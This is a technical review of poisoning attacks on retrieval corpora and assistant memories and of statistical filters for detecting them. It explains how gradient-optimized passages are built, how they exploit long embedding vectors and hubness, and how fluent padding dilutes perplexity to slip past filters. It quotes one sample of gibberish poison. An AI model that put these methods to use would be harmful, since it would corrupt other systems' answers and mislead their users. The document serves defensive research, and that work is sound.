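# Detecting Poisoned Corpus and Memory Entries by Perplexity, Embedding Position and Retrieval Frequency

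## How poisoned entries reach a model and where a filter can stop them

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program searches a collection of texts, the corpus, and passes the best matches to a large language model together with the user's question. This lets the model use recent or private documents that were not in its training data. Many AI assistants use the same kind of search for their memory, saving notes during one conversation and looking them up in later ones. Anyone who can add a text to the corpus or the memory can influence answers without changing the model or the question. Security researchers call this poisoning. A poisoned entry is a text that an attacker has placed in a corpus or memory so that the search returns it and it influences the answer.

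Some defenses try to detect poisoned entries statistically. These filters compute a score for each entry, such as how improbable its wording is, and reject the entry if the score crosses a limit, without checking whether the text is true.

Deployed assistants also face this threat. *Adversarial Hubness Detector* (Habler, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) describes a demonstration in which the security firm Zenity Labs used a single document to make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, answer questions confidently with false facts of the attacker's choosing. In 60 days of reviewing links in email traffic, Microsoft (2026) found 50 distinct attempts by 31 ordinary businesses to plant promotional notes in assistants' memories. The attempts varied in success between assistants and over time.

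### From stored text to answer

When an encyclopedia article enters a corpus, software first cuts it into passages. In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) obtained about 21 million passages of 100 words each from a 2018 copy of English Wikipedia. A model called a retriever then turns each passage into an embedding, a vector of several hundred numbers that gives the passage's position in a space with as many dimensions. The retriever also embeds queries, and it is trained to place a question close to the passages that answer it.

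When a user asks something, the retriever embeds the question as well and scores the stored passages against it. Two scores are common. For a query vector $q$ and a text vector $t$, the dot product is

$$q \cdot t = \sum_i q_i t_i,$$

and cosine similarity divides this by the lengths of the two vectors:

$$\cos(q,t) = \frac{q \cdot t}{\|q\|\,\|t\|}.$$

The length $\|t\|$ is the norm of the embedding. Cosine similarity depends only on the angle between the vectors, whereas the dot product also favors longer text vectors. For a query at (0.6, 0.8), a passage at the same point has a cosine similarity of 1.0, and a passage at (3, 0) has 0.6. Their dot products are 1.0 and 1.8, so the second passage ranks higher by dot product even though it points in a rather different direction from the query. Many systems scale every embedding to length one, which makes the two scores equal.

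Switching from the dot product to cosine similarity is not much of a defense. When Zou and colleagues attacked a system without access to its retriever, using questions from the Natural Questions dataset, they changed 97% of the targeted answers under the dot product and 99% under cosine similarity. The switch reduced their success in one case, from 90% to 83%, when they had full access to the retriever and the corpus was made up of web documents.

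The retriever returns the k stored texts with the highest scores (the top-k), and software places them in the model's context, the text from which the model produces its answer. Zou and colleagues used k = 5. No step in this procedure checks where a text came from. *The Price of Safety* (2026) notes that retrieval from assistants' memories ranks entries by similarity and never checks whether they can be trusted.

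### What a poisoned entry has to achieve

To succeed, a poisoned entry must meet two conditions. The retriever must return it for the target question (the retrieval condition), and its payload, the part meant to change what the model says or does, must work once it is in the model's context (the payload condition). Zou and colleagues, who call the second one the generation condition, compared texts that met one condition or both. They inserted five texts for each of 100 target questions per dataset and gave the model the top five retrieved passages. The table lists the share of inserted texts that reached the top five and the share of answers that matched the attacker's chosen answer. HotpotQA is a second question set, also built on Wikipedia.

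| Inserted text | Natural Questions: retrieved | Natural Questions: answer changed | HotpotQA: retrieved | HotpotQA: answer changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The target question alone | 100% | 3% | 100% | 6% |
| Gradient-optimized passage without a payload | 99% | 1% | 100% | 1% |
| Payload alone | 48% | 69% | 99% | 100% |
| Both parts together, no access to the retriever | 96% | 97% | 100% | 99% |

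An attacker creates a gradient-optimized passage by using the retriever's gradients to choose tokens (words or word fragments) that make the passage more similar to target queries. Such passages are very likely to be retrieved, but on their own they have almost no effect on the model's answer.

The payload-alone row matters more for filters. On Natural Questions, a false statement written without any attempt to make it retrievable reached the top five only about half the time. On HotpotQA it nearly always did, presumably because a statement about the subject of a question already resembles the question. Both conditions are necessary, but an entry can meet the first without special engineering, and a filter that looks for traces of such engineering will then find little.

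The two conditions also explain why "attack success rate" can refer to quite different results. *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages* (Zhong, Huang and colleagues, 2023) counted an attack as successful when at least one inserted passage appeared in the top 20. By that measure, a single passage succeeded on 84.2% of test queries against the Contriever retriever. Zou and colleagues tested the same method but counted changed answers, which gave the 1% in the table.

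In *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) describe an attacker who cannot edit an assistant's memory directly. This attacker must first make the assistant save an entry and control what it contains, and a later query must then retrieve it. The model may still not act on it. In *MEMSAD*, Gowda (2026) measured retrieval and action separately for AgentPoison, an attack whose entries respond to a secret trigger phrase in the query. In a memory of 1,000 entries, the search returned a poisoned entry for every triggered query. GPT-4o-mini carried out the attacker's action in 20% of cases when it could only reply in text and in 48% when it could use tools. A filter that stops retrieval prevents all of this harm, but the retrieval rate alone overstates how much harm the attack would cause without the filter.

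### A shared corpus and a personal memory

A filter has more entries to compare in a corpus than in a memory store. A corpus is large and often goes unchanged for a while. The ones Zou and colleagues attacked held between 2.7 and 21 million passages. An operator can scan such a collection in bulk, compare every passage with all the others and repeat the scan at night. Memory stores typically hold between a hundred and a thousand active entries per user, according to Gowda, and they grow one note at a time. To keep poisoned notes out, a filter has to judge every note as it arrives, with few others to compare it to.

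The oddest 1% of clean texts is about 27,000 examples in a corpus of 2.7 million, but only three in a memory of 300 notes. A memory filter will therefore usually need a baseline for normal text from another source. Small stores are also easier to poison, because a planted note competes with fewer entries for a place in the top-k. In Gowda's experiments, retrieval success for two attacks that needed no trigger fell by factors of 4.6 and 7.1 as the memory grew to 1,000 entries.

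Dash and colleagues distinguish four ways an assistant comes to save a note. It may save something because a text it reads explicitly tells it to, or because its standing instructions tell it to keep whatever seems relevant. It may also condense a long conversation into notes when space runs out or the session ends, or turn a completed task into a reusable procedure. They found that once an assistant decides to save a note, the note is typically stored without any check.

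On the last three routes, the model decides what to store and often writes the text itself. This rewording can hurt an attacker. When Gowda ran AgentPoison against Mem0, a memory product that has a language model process notes before storage, the rewording reduced retrieval of the poison from 100% to zero. Rewording can also help an attacker by making the poison harder to distinguish from other notes. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) describes an assistant that restates a malicious web page in its own words, so the resulting note reads like any other it has written. Rewording seems to destroy carefully chosen token strings but leave plausible false claims intact, and possibly better written.

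### Four statistics and the moments at which they are available

A filter can check entries before they are stored, scan entries already in the store, or check retrieved texts at query time before they reach the model. Few researchers have worked on defending the store itself. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang et al., 2026) reviews 135 works and counts 42 attacks that plant content before retrieval, against 4 defenses that mainly protect the integrity of stored content.

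Statistical filters draw on four properties of an entry:

- **Wording.** Perplexity, the exponential of a text's average negative log-probability per token under a language model, is high when the wording is unexpected.
- **Embedding position.** An entry may have an unusually long vector or lie away from the region that clean texts occupy.
- **Retrieval frequency.** A hub is a stored text that appears in the top-k for an unusually large share of queries.
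- **Similarity to queries.** Poison has to lie close to the questions it targets, so an entry that matches users' queries very closely is a candidate for rejection.

What each statistic needs as input decides when a defender can compute it.

| Statistic | Before storage | During a scan | At query time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | Yes, from the text alone | Yes | Yes, at a cost in delay |
| Embedding position | Yes, given a sample of clean embeddings | Yes | Yes |
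| Retrieval frequency | Only as an estimate from prepared queries | Yes, by running many queries | Only from records of earlier searches |
| Similarity to queries | Only against past or expected queries | Only against past or expected queries | Yes, against the actual query |

Wording is the least demanding of the four. *MemPoison* (2026), a study of attacks on assistants' memories, includes a baseline that applies only a perplexity threshold to each candidate note before storage. Computing perplexity at query time is slow. In *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, Kumar and Sahaym (2026) timed several filters on a desktop processor without a graphics card. The perplexity check took about half a second per query, while a filter based on embedding position took less than half a millisecond. Since a passage's perplexity does not depend on the query, an operator could compute it once at storage and keep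 the number.

A scan is the most natural place to measure retrieval frequency. The tool that Habler and colleagues built runs a large sample of queries against an existing index and counts how often each item comes back. Pathak and Sharma (2026), in *When Global Gating Is Enough*, object that with periodic scans, a poisoned entry stays live until the next scan. They instead test each new document against a fixed set of "sentinel" queries and hold it back if it would enter the top-k for too many of them. This removes the delay for attacks that the sentinels cover, and Pathak and Sharma keep a periodic scan as a backstop for the rest. Gowda's memory filter has a similar limit, because before storage it can compare a note only with recent queries, and the attacker's target query may not have come up yet.

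### Counting a filter's errors

Suppose a store holds 1,000 clean entries and 10 poisoned ones. A filter scores each entry and flags for rejection any that score above its operating threshold. In this example, it flags 20 clean entries and 8 poisoned ones.

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |
| Poisoned | 8 | 2 | 10 |

The false-positive rate is the share of clean entries that the filter rejects, here 20 in 1,000, or 2%. The miss rate is the share of poisoned entries that it lets through, here 2 in 10, or 20%. Of the 28 entries the filter rejects, 8 are poisoned, about 29%. Lowering the threshold would catch more poisoned entries but also reject more clean ones.

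The share of alarms that are true falls as poisoned entries become rarer. With the same two error rates and the same 10 poisoned entries among 100,000 clean ones, the filter would raise 2,008 alarms, of which only 8 would be true. The share can be even lower in real corpora. At a false-positive rate of 1%, a filter run over the 2.7 million passages of the Natural Questions corpus would reject about 27,000 clean ones, while the attack by Zou and colleagues needed five poisoned passages per question. Whether that is tolerable depends on what happens to flagged entries. Losing one passage in a hundred may barely affect an archive, but 27,000 passages are too many to review by hand, and an assistant fails its user if it drops a note about their allergy.

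Defenders usually set the threshold from clean data alone. They score a sample of trusted entries and choose a value that only, for example, 1% of them exceed. The actual rejection rate can differ from this target. Kumar and Sahaym set two filters to reject 1% of clean texts and tested them on four corpora. The perplexity filter rejected 0.3% of clean texts, and the filter based on embedding position rejected 10.3%. Combining several checks adds false positives if any one check can reject an entry. Aegis, the open-source memory software that *Utility Under Attack* (2026) evaluates, has four such checks, which run from length limits to a verdict by a language model. Each can catch poison that the others miss, but it can also reject clean entries that the others accept.

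Researchers often summarize a filter by its AUROC, the probability that a random poisoned entry scores as more suspicious than a random clean one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect ranking. In the example there are 10 × 1,000 = 10,000 pairs of one poisoned and one clean entry, so an AUROC of 0.95 would mean that the poisoned entry has the higher score in 9,500 of them. The counts in the table only narrow the AUROC to between 0.784 and 0.996. The 8 flagged poisoned entries score higher than the 980 clean entries that passed, so at least 7,840 pairs are ranked correctly. The 2 missed poisoned entries score lower than the 20 flagged clean ones, so at least 40 pairs are ranked incorrectly. Nor does a high AUROC determine the miss rate at the threshold a defender has set, because AUROC involves no threshold.

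## Why passages optimized token by token look abnormal

Many later studies build on or compare against an attack that Zhong and colleagues published in 2023. Earlier attacks on retrieval mostly edited a passage to raise its rank for one query or a small set of them. Zhong and colleagues instead produced new passages that a retriever would return for a wide range of questions, including ones the attacker had never seen. The passages read as gibberish because of the quantity the attack maximizes.

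### The objective and the search

The attacker starts with a sample of n queries. Write $E_q(q_i)$ for the embedding of a query and $E_p(a)$ for the embedding of a passage $a$. The attack looks for the sequence of tokens with the highest average dot product:

$$J(a) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} E_q(q_i)\cdot E_p(a) = \bar{q}\cdot E_p(a).$$

The second form follows because the average of the passage embedding's dot products with the query embeddings equals its dot product with their mean, $\bar{q}$. The attacker therefore optimizes the passage against a single vector, however many queries they target.

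Finding text that embeds well against this vector is hard because tokens are discrete. An attacker cannot nudge a word slightly in a better direction, and testing every possible token at every position would take far too many runs of the retriever. Zhong and colleagues therefore adapted HotFlip, a method from 2018 for finding word changes that fool text classifiers. It uses the fact that a retriever begins by looking up a learned vector $e_t$ for each token $t$. The gradient of $J$ with respect to that vector gives the direction in which a small change would raise the score fastest. Treating the score as a straight line in that direction gives an estimate of what happens when token $t'$ replaces token $t$:

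$$\Delta J \approx (e_{t'} - e_t)\cdot \nabla_{e_t} J.$$

The term with $e_t$ is the same for every candidate, so candidates can be ranked by $e_{t'}\cdot\nabla_{e_t} J$, the dot product of the candidate's vector and the gradient. If the gradient is (0.5, −0.2), a candidate at (0.8, 0.1) scores 0.38 and one at (0.2, −0.6) scores 0.22, so the first ranks higher. A single matrix multiplication scores the whole vocabulary this way. These scores can be wrong because the gradient is reliable only for small changes, and swapping a token can change the vector a lot. Zhong and colleagues therefore ran the best-ranked candidates through the retriever and kept the one that raised the similarity most.

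Each 50-token passage began as a random passage from the corpus and went through 5,000 replacement steps. To make several passages, Zhong and colleagues used k-means to sort the queries into a chosen number of clusters, then optimized one passage for each cluster.

The single passage that reached the top 20 for 84.2% of test queries was made for Contriever, a retriever trained without labeled questions, and tested on Natural Questions. For a version of Contriever fine-tuned on MS MARCO, a collection of real search queries, the published rate was only 0.5%. With 50 passages, the rates rose to 99.4% for the original Contriever and 80.9% for the fine-tuned version. On three other retrievers, 50 passages reached only 19% to 34% of queries, but 500 passages (less than 0.02% of the corpus) reached at least half of the test queries on every retriever tested.

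The passages worked on corpora they had not been made for. Fifty passages optimized on Natural Questions reached the top 20 for 94.1% of questions in a financial collection and 69.6% in a collection of debating arguments, the lowest rate among the eight other collections. But passages optimized for Contriever succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on its fine-tuned version, and never on a different family of retrievers. An attacker using this method needs to know which retriever a system uses, but not what its corpus contains or exactly what its users will ask.

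### Improbable wording

$J$ does not depend on how likely one word is to follow another. At each step, the search picks the token that raises the similarity most, whether or not it fits its neighbors. Over 5,000 steps, each of the 50 positions comes up for replacement about 100 times, so little of the original passage is likely to survive. Starting from natural text also made little difference. When Zhong and colleagues started from 50 blank placeholder tokens instead, the success rate of ten passages against Contriever fell only from 98.1% to 95.8%.

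One published passage for a group of questions about basketball contains the run "rookie russell arbitration outrageous bull mega litter bulls elk parades scanning outta". Some of the words still relate to the questions, since Bill Russell was a famous player and the Bulls are a team, but they appear in no grammatical order.

Retrievers do little to push the search toward grammatical text, because they give scrambled text an embedding close to the original's. *Tricking Retrievers with Influential Tokens* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that shuffling or even reversing the tokens of a sentence barely changed its similarity to the original, whereas deleting an important word such as "fastest" lowered it sharply. The search therefore gains a great deal from choosing the right words but almost nothing from putting them in order.

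An objective without a language term can produce extremely unnatural text. Zhong and colleagues also ran a version of their attack on BM25, an older search method that matches words instead of comparing embeddings. The best passage for a group of queries consisted of repeated tokens, such as "what" 50 times, and 50 such passages did not reach the top results for any test query. Passages optimized against embedding-based retrievers are more varied and much more effective, but they are still improbable as language. GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, almost perfectly separated the passages aimed at Contriever from Wikipedia text by their likelihood.

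### Long vectors

The objective can also be written as

$$J(a) = \|\bar{q}\|\,\|E_p(a)\|\cos\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the passage and the mean query. The attacker cannot change $\|\bar{q}\|$. That leaves two ways to raise the score: turning the passage toward the queries or making its vector longer.

Turning a passage's embedding toward the queries has a limit when the queries differ. If two queries are at (1, 0) and (0, 1), a poisoned passage whose embedding has length one and points halfway between them has a dot product of 0.71 with each. A clean passage that answers the first query, with an embedding of the same length, might score 0.9 on that query and rank higher. If the poisoned embedding keeps its direction but doubles in length, its dot product with both queries rises to 1.41, which no embedding of length one can match. The extra length makes up for an imprecise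 direction on every query that lies on roughly the right side of the space.

Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas (2025) measured this effect in *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval*, using a variant of the attack in which the attacker knows no queries and instead targets the centers of groups of corpus passages. On ArguAna, a collection of debating arguments, the embeddings of poisoned passages made against Contriever had an average norm of 8.51, compared with 1.69 for normal passages. With that norm, a poisoned passage needs a cosine similarity of only about 0.2 to outscore a normal passage whose embedding points in exactly the same direction as the query's. This helps explain why poisoned passages amounting to 0.01% of the corpus reached the top 20 for more than 80% of queries.

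The same attack on Dragon+, a stronger retriever that also uses the dot product, produced norms of 70.87 against 65.65, an increase of 8% compared with a fivefold increase for Contriever. The absolute numbers are not comparable between the two models, but the ratios are. Dragon+ was also much harder to attack. How much the search can lengthen a vector evidently depends on the retriever. In *GASLITEing the Retrieval*, Ben-Tov and Sharif (2025) saw the same pattern with their stronger attack, GASLITE. Among dot-product retrievers, it succeeded more often where it could produce longer vectors. They leave open why this is possible with some models and not others.

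A long vector doesn't help an attacker who optimizes for cosine similarity. Zou and colleagues' attack lost little effectiveness when they switched to cosine similarity, so poison does not always need the extra length. They aimed each text at one known question, and the vector of such a text can point in the question's direction without being long. Length matters most when an attacker wants a few passages to be retrieved for many different questions under the dot product. Zhong and colleagues suggested capping vector norms to counter such passages.

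### Retrieval for many queries

An attacker who averages over many queries is trying to create a hub, a passage that is retrieved for unusually many queries. The Natural Questions test set has 3,452 queries, so retrieving 20 passages for each gives 69,040 results. In a corpus of about 2.7 million passages, each passage appears an average of 0.026 times. The single passage that succeeded on 84.2% of the queries appeared about 2,900 times, more than 100,000 times the average.

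Splitting the queries among more passages makes each passage less conspicuous. With 50 passages and a success rate of 99.4%, each appears for about 69 queries on average, or more if several appear for the same query, which is still thousands of times the corpus average. But retrieval frequency is a weaker signal when the attacker targets fewer queries, and a passage written for one question may appear for little else. Splitting the queries into clusters also reduces the need for long vectors, because the query vectors within a cluster already point in similar directions.

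Hubs can also arise under cosine similarity, where a vector's length has no effect. Ben-Tov and Sharif found that, among retrievers using cosine similarity, the more vulnerable ones tended to crowd their embeddings together, so that even unrelated texts had high similarity. In such a space, one passage can lie close to many queries at once. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar relation on MS MARCO, with a correlation of 0.91 between crowding and attack success across only seven retrievers. Training a small model to spread its embeddings out did not make it more robust to reworded queries, and the study did not find that crowding causes the weakness.

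### Searching without gradients

DIGA, an attack built by Wang and colleagues, is a useful test of whether gradients produce the gibberish in optimized passages, and whether an attacker without access to the retriever's weights would write something more natural. It uses a genetic algorithm instead of gradients, keeping a population of candidate passages, recombining the ones that score best and making random changes to them. It needs only the embeddings that the retriever returns.

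Wang and colleagues used GPT-2 to measure the perplexity of 50 passages from each of several methods. Passages from HotFlip and DIGA both had high perplexity, though DIGA's was somewhat lower. Wang and colleagues suggest that HotFlip tends to pick more unusual tokens. DIGA favors words that are distinctive in the corpus, which may keep its passages closer to real vocabulary, but like HotFlip it does not select for a likely word order.

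Their third method uses Vec2Text, a model trained to reconstruct a text from its embedding. Researchers developed it to study how much private information embeddings reveal, but an attacker can also use it to generate text that matches the mean query embedding. Because Vec2Text learned to write natural language, its passages had the lowest perplexity of all. The table shows how often at least one of 50 passages from each method reached the top 20 with GTR-base, a retriever from Google. NFCorpus is a medical collection, FiQA is the financial one, and SciDocs consists of scientific papers.

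| Method | Uses gradients | Perplexity | Natural Questions | NFCorpus | FiQA | SciDocs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip | Yes | High | 9.6% | 71.2% | 25.2% | 14.3% |
| DIGA | No | High | 5.2% | 44.3% | 14.3% | 20.3% |
| Vec2Text | No | Lowest | 4.3% | 38.7% | 11.9% | 26.5% |

Neither DIGA nor Vec2Text uses gradients, but only DIGA's passages have high perplexity, because Vec2Text favors likely text and DIGA does not. Vec2Text came close to DIGA on three collections and beat it on the fourth, so the retriever does not require abnormal wording, which is a by-product of the search. The HotFlip row probably understates that method, because Wang and colleagues ran it for 500 steps instead of 5,000 to save time.

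DIGA selects passages by cosine similarity to the mean query, so its search does not favor long vectors, even when the retriever under attack uses the dot product. A filter on vector length is therefore less likely to catch DIGA's passages than those of Zhong and colleagues, but a filter on wording can still detect them. Wang and colleagues add that an attacker will often attach such a passage to a longer, fluent payload. The payload then dominates the per-token average, which lowers the perplexity of the whole entry.

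An attacker can run this kind of search without access to the retriever's weights. *TROPT* (2026), a software framework for optimizing text token by token, includes a random search that works on commercial embedding models available only through a provider's interface. According to *TROPT*, this search produced the most effective corpus-poisoning attack yet tested against proprietary embedding models.

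### How far the early numbers generalize

Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas reran Zhong and colleagues' code and confirmed most of the results, but found one large discrepancy. The table shows the share of Natural Questions test queries for which at least one poisoned passage reached the top 20. DPR and ANCE are older retrievers trained on labeled questions.

| Retriever | Zhong and colleagues: 1 passage | 10 | 50 | Reproduction: 1 passage | 10 | 50 |
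|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 84.2% | 98.1% | 99.4% | 80.1% | 97.2% | 99.2% |
| Contriever, fine-tuned | 0.5% | 52.5% | 80.9% | 48.4% | 84.0% | 96.0% |
| DPR, trained on Natural Questions | 0.0% | 3.8% | 18.8% | 0.0% | 1.3% | 7.0% |
| DPR, trained on several datasets | 0.0% | 10.6% | 28.3% | 0.0% | 7.0% | 24.4% |
| ANCE | 1.0% | 14.7% | 34.3% | 1.0% | 14.3% | 34.5% |

The researchers who ran the reproduction suspected that the 0.5% was a misprint and wrote to Zhong and colleagues, but had received no reply by publication. A single misprint would not explain the whole difference, since the fine-tuned model was more vulnerable in all six comparisons. On MS MARCO, 50 passages reached 95.3% of queries in the reproduction and 34.9% in the original. The 0.5% is therefore doubtful evidence that fine-tuning protects a retriever. In both sets of results, however, the training that DPR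 and ANCE received does seem to be associated with greater resistance.

The bigger problem with generalizing from these numbers is Contriever itself. Ben-Tov and Sharif tested nine popular retrievers and called Contriever "unusually susceptible" and unrepresentative of the others, although earlier evaluations often used it. When they added the user's question to a harmful statement, the resulting text reached the top ten for 96% of questions with Contriever and 33% with MiniLM, a small retriever that uses cosine similarity. When they used GASLITE to target a broad mix of search queries, even 100 passages reached the top ten for only about 5% to 20% of queries on most models. Contriever is more vulnerable partly because it uses the dot product, which leaves room for very long vectors. It may also be more vulnerable because, unlike the other models, it had not been trained on MS MARCO, the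 source of the test queries.

Newer retrievers built on large language models resist the original attack even better. Li and colleagues (2026) tested this with 50 passages per dataset and an optimized version of HotFlip. On Natural Questions, the attack succeeded on 94.8% of queries with the fine-tuned Contriever, 21.2% with BGE-M3, 5.2% with Qwen3-Embedding-8B and 0% with GTE, a seven-billion-parameter model. The rate also varied by dataset, and for BGE-M3 it was 55.0% on HotpotQA. Passages made for one retriever succeeded on fewer than 1% of queries with any other. This held for all eight retrievers and three datasets tested.

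These low rates come from one attack with an ambitious goal, reaching questions of all kinds with a few passages, so they do not show that the retrievers are safe from token-level optimization. GASLITE put its passage in the top ten for every known query that Ben-Tov and Sharif tried individually, including on three newer models. With ten passages in a corpus of 8.8 million, it reached the top ten for more than half of unseen queries about a chosen subject on six of the nine main retrievers.

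The lack of transfer also offers little protection when a system uses a public retriever. Ben-Tov and Sharif optimized ten passages for MiniLM using web search queries about Harry Potter, then added them to the text of the novels in OpenWebUI, a chat application that uses MiniLM by default. At least one of the passages ranked in the top three for 65% of 20 new questions, and 35% of the answers portrayed the character negatively.

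Some of the early success also depended on optimizing lists of tokens, as Zhong and colleagues did, although an attacker can normally insert only text. Converting such a list to text and splitting it into tokens again often produces different tokens from the ones the attacker chose. Ben-Tov and Sharif found that this was the main reason the older method did poorly in their single-query tests, where it reached the top ten for 49% of queries with Contriever. GASLITE discards candidates whose tokens change in the conversion.

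The choice of retriever affects how easily a filter can detect poisoned passages, as well as how often the attack works. HotFlip passages optimized against Contriever have vectors several times the normal length and are retrieved for thousands of queries. A filter tested only on those passages may find much weaker signals with a retriever like Dragon+, where the poisoned vectors are only 8% longer than normal, or in a system that uses cosine similarity. Improbable wording is a more consistent signal across retrievers. Against DIVER, a newer retriever, the attack in Li and colleagues' 2026 study produced strings that mix English word fragments with pieces of Chinese, Turkish and German.

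## Perplexity filters and how they are calibrated

A language model reads text from left to right and gives each token a probability that depends on the tokens before it. For a text of $n$ tokens, $x_1$ to $x_n$, perplexity is

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right).$$

Each term $-\ln p$ is the token's surprisal, measured in nats. If four tokens have probabilities of 0.2, 0.1, 0.25 and 0.05, their surprisals are 1.61, 2.30, 1.39 and 3.00. The average is 2.07, so the perplexity is $e^{2.07}$, or about 8, the same as if every token had a probability of 1/8. If the last probability is 0.00001 instead, its surprisal is 11.51, the average rises to 4.20 and the perplexity rises to about 67. One very improbable token can therefore multiply the perplexity of a short text several times.

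### From prompts to passages

The perplexity filters that researchers now test on corpora come from work on chatbots. In 2023, an attack called GCG could make a chatbot comply with a harmful request by adding a string of about 20 optimized tokens. Like the retrieval attacks based on HotFlip, GCG selects tokens by gradient and produces gibberish. Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, used GPT-2 to measure the perplexity of 1,407 GCG prompts and about 175,000 ordinary ones. Nearly 90% of the GCG prompts scored above 1,000, and all scored above 200 except leftover starting strings that did not work as attacks. But some ordinary prompts scored ten times higher than the attacks.

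Many of those ordinary prompts were very short, whereas a GCG prompt is fairly long because it contains a full request plus the added string. Alon and Kamfonas therefore trained a classifier on two features, perplexity and length. On test data it caught 355 of 359 GCG prompts but none of the 23 attacks that people had written by hand. The filter in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) also missed few GCG prompts, at most 1% on any of five models.

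Zhong and colleagues applied the same idea to retrieval and got near-perfect separation with GPT-2, but they tested only 10 optimized passages, set no threshold and gave no false-positive rate. Even if a filter catches 10 out of 10 independent examples, its true miss rate could still be up to about 26% at the 95% confidence level. The passages were also the easiest kind to detect, because the attack had optimized all 50 tokens and there was no readable payload to lower the average perplexity.

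### Harmless text with high scores

Perplexity scores from different models are not directly comparable, because models differ in what they have learned and in how they divide text into tokens. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) lists this as one of the main drawbacks of computing perplexity with large language models. A defender who changes the scoring model has to recalibrate the threshold.

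Most of the studies here use GPT-2, which is small, free and quick to run. It is unclear whether a larger model would do better. *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tests three scoring models in a filter called RAGuard. On Natural Questions, against the attack by Zou and colleagues, the filter missed 3.8% of poisoned texts with GPT-2, 4.9% with a model of 560 million parameters and 6.6% with one of 1.3 billion. The filter therefore missed more with the 1.3-billion-parameter model than with the 560-million one, although Cheng and colleagues suggest that more parameters help.

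High perplexity means only that the model predicted the wording poorly, which can happen for many harmless reasons. Alon and Kamfonas found high scores for program code, mathematical expressions, misspellings, odd symbols and text in languages other than English. GPT-2 was trained mostly on English web pages, so an ordinary sentence in another language can score high. Names and tables can score high even with an ideal model. If a three-digit number forms one token and nothing before it indicates which number is coming, that model can give it a probability of only about 0.001. A column of such numbers has a perplexity of about 1,000, which is within the range of GCG prompts.

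Short texts are a particular problem for memory filters because many notes are only a few words long. The first words of a text are hard to predict because they have little or no context, and in a short note they make up much of the average. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) reports GPT-2 perplexities of 137 for "This film is good", 237 for "This film is bad" and 1,045 for the misspelled "This film is goodd". Single-word messages such as "yes" and "thanks" had no valid score in Alon and Kamfonas's data. A defender can reduce these errors by comparing each text with others of the same kind and similar length, but this requires enough clean examples of every kind.

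### Setting the threshold

To reject 1% of clean texts, a defender with 1,000 trusted samples would set the threshold at about the tenth-highest score. Even if the samples are representative, the true false-positive rate will vary by chance, usually between about 0.5% and 1.7%. With 100 samples, the threshold is the highest score, and the true rate could range from nearly zero to almost 4%.

A perplexity threshold calibrated on one kind of text can produce more false positives on another. Jain and colleagues set their threshold at the highest perplexity in a collection of harmful requests without optimized strings, so that none of those requests would trigger the filter. The filter then rejected an average of 6.3% of ordinary instructions from another collection. A version that scored short stretches of text rejected an average of 8.9%, ranging from 2.5% to 16.2% depending on the scoring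 model. Jain and colleagues concluded that rejecting about one in ten harmless requests would be unacceptable, and suggested using the filter to flag suspicious prompts for further checks.

Other researchers have set thresholds using known attacks. Alon and Kamfonas found that the best single cutoff for their mix of prompts was 997. *Safeguarding RAG Pipelines with GMTP* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) used 200 for passages because HotFlip attacks in earlier work had scored above 1,000. Neither number is a sensible default for other data. A cutoff of 200 barely affected the quality of search results in Kim and colleagues' tests on long passages, but it would reject a short note such as "This film is bad".

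A threshold based on attacks also depends on which retriever the attacker targeted. Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues (2025), in *RAGPart & RAGMask*, added HotFlip tokens to irrelevant documents so that four different retrievers would return them. They placed the tokens either together or spread through the document. The table gives the GPT-2 perplexity of the resulting documents. Clean documents scored 143 in both collections.

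| Retriever | Natural Questions: together | Natural Questions: spread out | FiQA: together | FiQA: spread out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 989 | 1,827 | 274 | 631 |
| ANCE | 5,726 | 12,021 | 466 | 1,095 |
| Multilingual E5 | 113 | 392 | 86 | 252 |
| GTE-large | 224 | 447 | 113 | 303 |

In three cases, the poisoned documents had lower perplexity than clean ones. Many of the tokens that worked in those cases were probably quite predictable, because adding improbable tokens should not lower a document's average perplexity. Pathmanathan and colleagues conclude that perplexity filters are effective against gradient-based attacks. Their results clearly support this for ANCE, but not for E5 when the tokens stand together. Improbable wording is therefore a less reliable sign of token-level optimization than the early results with Contriever suggested.

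### Dilution

Perplexity averages over the whole text, so an attacker can hide gibberish by surrounding it with ordinary prose. Suppose a passage contains 50 optimized tokens with an average surprisal of 8 nats and 150 ordinary tokens with an average of 3. On their own, the optimized tokens have a perplexity of $e^8$, about 2,980. The average for the whole passage is

$$\frac{50 \times 8 + 150 \times 3}{200} = 4.25,$$

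which gives a perplexity of only about 70. Much less padding would be enough to pass a threshold of 200, since 59 ordinary tokens would bring the passage just below it. A readable payload can serve as the padding.

Whether dilution defeats a filter in practice depends on the ratio of ordinary text to optimized tokens. Kim and colleagues tested a version of Zou and colleagues' attack that joins 30 optimized tokens to a paragraph of false information. Their perplexity filter, with a threshold of 200 on the whole text, still removed at least 99.6% of these passages, so the paragraphs were evidently too short, or the optimized tokens too improbable, for dilution to work. Cheng and colleagues, also using GPT-2, got a different result for the same attack on Natural Questions. Their whole-text filter missed 40.7% of the poison and rejected 19.7% of clean texts even when there was no attack. The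 choice of threshold alone is unlikely to explain this, because changing it would have reduced one of these error rates but raised the other.

### Windows and halves

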